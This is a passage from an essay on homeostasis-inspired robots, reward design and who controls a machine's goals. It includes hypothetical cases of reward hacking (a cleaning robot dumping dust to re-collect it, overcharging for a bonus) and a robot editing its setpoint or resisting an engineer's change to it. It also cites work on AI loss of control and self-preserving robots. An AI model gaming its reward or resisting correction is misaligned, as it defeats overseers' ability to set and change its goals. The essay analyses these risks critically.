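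The theory also explains actions that come before any error. In one experiment, researchers gave animals a signal before injecting them with alcohol, which lowered their body temperature. Over eight days the drop gradually disappeared, because the animals learned to warm up at the signal. When the signal came without alcohol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learns the same response, since warming up early reduces its total deviation from normal temperature over the next day. A robot could learn the same way to recharge before a long climb, while a controller that waits for a low battery would not.

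Someone who believes in internal norms can reply that the editable number was never the norm, because a setpoint can itself be wrong, as in the animal with dangerously high blood pressure. That is correct, and it shows why an engineer should keep a robot's target separate from the limits beyond which the robot breaks. But engineers already find such limits on data sheets, such as a battery's. To show that internal norms add anything more, the believer needs an example of a machine for which staying within its limits is more than meeting a specification.

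### Machines with something to lose

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) propose using recent work on soft materials to build robots on the principle of homeostasis. The two argue that treating intelligence as the ability to achieve goals leaves open whose goals they are, and that an intelligent agent should have self-preservation as a goal of its own. They say these robots would have equivalents of feelings, work better across varied environments and help researchers study consciousness. Science News, in *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, describes the basic step as giving a robot the ability to sense danger to its own existence.

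The 2022 paper tests the claim about varied environments with a network that classifies handwritten digits. The network's learning rate (how much each example changes its weights) starts at 0.005. Every 100 steps, the digit it has just classified can change that rate. A digit from 5 to 9 would raise it by 0.0005, and a digit from 0 to 4 would lower it by the same amount. The network simulates retraining itself on recent examples, once at the present rate and once at the changed one, and accepts the digit if the changed rate gives better accuracy.

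Man and colleagues then made the task unstable by swapping labels, so that, for example, every 0 was labelled "nine" and every 9 "zero". With no swaps, a network with a constant learning rate was slightly more accurate than the one that adjusted its own rate. With 500 swaps in each pass through the data, or one every 100 digits, the constant-rate network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the self-adjusting network kept improving. The self-adjusting network raised its rate when swaps became frequent but was slow to lower it when they became rare again.

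The result is real, but vulnerability may not explain it. The digits only restrict how the network can change its learning rate. After a low digit it can keep the rate or lower it, and after a high digit it can keep the rate or raise it. A network that tested both directions every time, with no digits to accept, would have more options and would not be vulnerable. Man and colleagues compared their network with one whose rate was constant and one whose rate changed randomly, but neither comparison separates the benefit of being vulnerable from the benefit of testing different rates. They say they did not compare it with Adam, a standard method that adjusts the size of learning steps automatically.

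The network may not even be vulnerable to its own mistakes. In the published pseudocode, the effect on the learning rate depends on the network's classification, not on the true digit. If it classifies a 9 as a 4, its learning rate falls as it would for a 4, although a 9 should raise it. By contrast, a hungry animal that eats a pebble after mistaking it for a berry gets no nourishment.

More recent designs put more of the machine at risk. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) lists ways to do this in simulation. A designer can make an agent's sensors less precise when its energy is low, limit its force or computation, or include states that permanently destroy its ability to act or learn. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) uses estimates of the agent's internal state as the agent's main reward and also to adjust how it learns. *Linking Homeostasis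 to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review, mentions another design in which separate sub-agents each learn to satisfy one need and compete over the next action.

If a robot's chance of finding its charger on any trip equals its charge, so that it is 80% at a charge of 80 and 20% at a charge of 20, training should teach it to turn back earlier than a robot whose sensors always work equally well. If low power weakens the real robot's camera, the engineer should include this in the simulation, as she would any other fact about the hardware. If it doesn't, adding the weakness makes the robot less reliable. An engineer might still add it in the hope that the robot will learn something more general, but the 2022 experiment doesn't establish that it would.

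*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) defines a vulnerable body as one whose condition affects its ability to look after itself. Some of its agents can observe a partner's internal state as well as their own. *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025) reports that research has found such agents helping others only when their homeostatic states are coupled, so that one agent's condition affects the other's.

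Observing another agent's need may not be enough to make an agent help. Suppose each agent's drive is the square of its distance from a setpoint of 100, and its reward is the drop in its drive. One agent is at 100 and its partner is at 60. Giving the partner 10 units raises the giver's drive from 0 to 100, a reward of −100, however clearly it perceives that the partner is hungry. The partner's drive falls from 1,600 to 900. If half the partner's drive counts as the giver's own, the reward for giving is −100 + 350 = +250. This is useful for design because it implies that information about others' needs won't change what an agent does unless those needs enter its reward. But the designer chooses the coupling, and with a coupling of one tenth, the reward for giving would be −30 and the helping would stop.

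### When the reward is wrong

A misspecified reward is one that a system can earn without doing what its designer wanted. Keramati and Gutkin's model of overeating has the same structure. They add a bonus to the reward for very tasty food, regardless of what the animal needs. In their simulations, agents that started 50 units below the setpoint ate normal food until they reached it. Agents given tasty food with the same nutritional content settled above the setpoint.

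Suppose drive is the square of the distance from the setpoint, each bite adds 1 unit, and the agent looks only one bite ahead. At the setpoint, another bite raises drive by 1. Four units above it, another bite raises drive by 9, from 16 to 25. With a bonus of 9 per bite, the agent gains by eating until it is four units over.

An engineer could make this mistake by adding a bonus every time a robot plugs itself in, to help it learn faster. The robot then overcharges and wears out its battery. Overcharging is an error by the engineer's standard, but it earns reward, so training strengthens it. On the historical view, it may therefore even become something the robot is supposed to do.

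On the self-maintenance view, a sufficiently lifelike robot would be wrong to ruin the battery it depends on. The engineer would agree, but the repair is still to remove the bonus. The view also doesn't help when a bad reward harms people but not the robot. Suppose a cleaning robot earns a reward for each gram of dust it collects, and learns to empty its bag on the carpet and collect the dust again. The robot stays charged and undamaged, so it does nothing wrong by a standard based on its own survival, even though its owner would object.

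A robot that could edit its own setpoint would cause a different problem. Suppose its charge is 70 and its setpoint is 100. If its reward depends on whatever setpoint is in memory at the time, changing the setpoint to 70 removes a drive of 30 and earns a reward of 30 without any charging. If it instead evaluates future states by its present setpoint, it gains nothing by making the change, but it has an incentive to stop an engineer from making it, since a robot that aims for 70 will stay 30 units short of 100. The engineer wants to avoid both outcomes, so she has to decide who can write to the memory that holds the setpoint, and calling the setpoint the robot's own would not help her decide.

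### Who sets the target, and who can change it

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, put this question at the centre of AI safety. They define control as the ability to set goals that are attainable but not already certain to be met, and to achieve them reliably. They distinguish the entity that sets a goal from the system it uses to achieve it, but allow the two to overlap. The entity may be any person, group or machine that can set goals.

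They name four things an entity needs in order to be in control, and a heating system can fail at each. The resident must be able to set and reset the goal, which a jammed dial prevents. The loop of sensing, deciding and intervening must work, and a biased sensor breaks it. The system needs enough capacity to counter disturbances, which an undersized heater lacks. The goals of its parts must fit the larger goal, and they don't if a second thermostat is running an air conditioner against the heater. All four are failures of the resident's control, and an engineer could diagnose them without asking whether a thermostat has norms.

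Chin and colleagues also argue that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. If scheduling software disrupts a city's food deliveries, residents lose some control over what they eat, even if the software has no goal. Anyone who looked for danger only in machines with their own purposes would miss this. A machine that does set goals is a further problem, but we can look for it by changing its target and watching whether it restores the old one. This tests whether the machine has power over its target, not what is good for the machine.

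Norms between people and machines also need engineering. In *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!*, Sileno (2024) proposes "normware" as a third level of description beside hardware and software. It covers rules about how a computational system should behave, what counts as what, and what people may expect. For example, the lease on a rented flat might let the tenant set the thermostat anywhere from 16 to 22 °C and let the landlord override it to stop pipes freezing. A setting of 25 °C would break the rule even though the heater could reach that temperature.

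Sileno argues that no one can write such rules perfectly in advance, so designers should build in points where people can appeal or overrule a decision. He treats this as governance, meaning who has the power to do what, in which circumstances and for what purpose. Purpose is a useful addition to "who sets the target, and who can change it". A repairer who finds the room at 18 °C and the dial at 20 °C needs to know whether the tenant wanted comfort or a low bill. But that purpose is the tenant's, so Sileno's account supports asking about purposes without attributing one to the thermostat.

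In *The Purpose of Purpose*, Worley suggests that we might do better to align AI with human purposes than with human values, partly because purposes change less easily. In his example, someone may want cake, but the purpose behind the desire is to stay alive, which takes calories. An engineer following this advice would build an assistant that serves the lasting aims behind people's requests. This is often sensible, since someone who asks for the shortest route probably wants to arrive soon and would like to know if the road is closed.

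The difficulty is choosing which of a person's purposes to serve. On Worley's account, even people who have lost their purpose still carry out some purpose, though they may not endorse it. An assistant that served every such purpose could help a smoker keep up a habit he is trying to break. The self-maintenance view puts survival first, but an assistant built on it might try to feed a hunger striker against her will. Asking who has the right to set the target gives a better answer. The hunger striker has that right because it is her life, and she can tell the assistant what she wants.

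Accepting internal normativity could still change whether an engineer builds a vulnerable machine, and how she treats it afterwards. Man and colleagues raise the worry that robots built for self-preservation may be dangerous, and mention a proposal to give them empathy too. If such a robot also had interests, then draining its battery for a test, or changing its setpoint to a level that destroys it, might wrong the robot as well as waste money. But the modest kind of norm by which a bacterium's enzyme is supposed to make a toxin gives no one a duty to the bacterium. An engineer would need a reason to think the robot could feel harm, and the fact that it returns to its charger when its battery is low is not such a reason.
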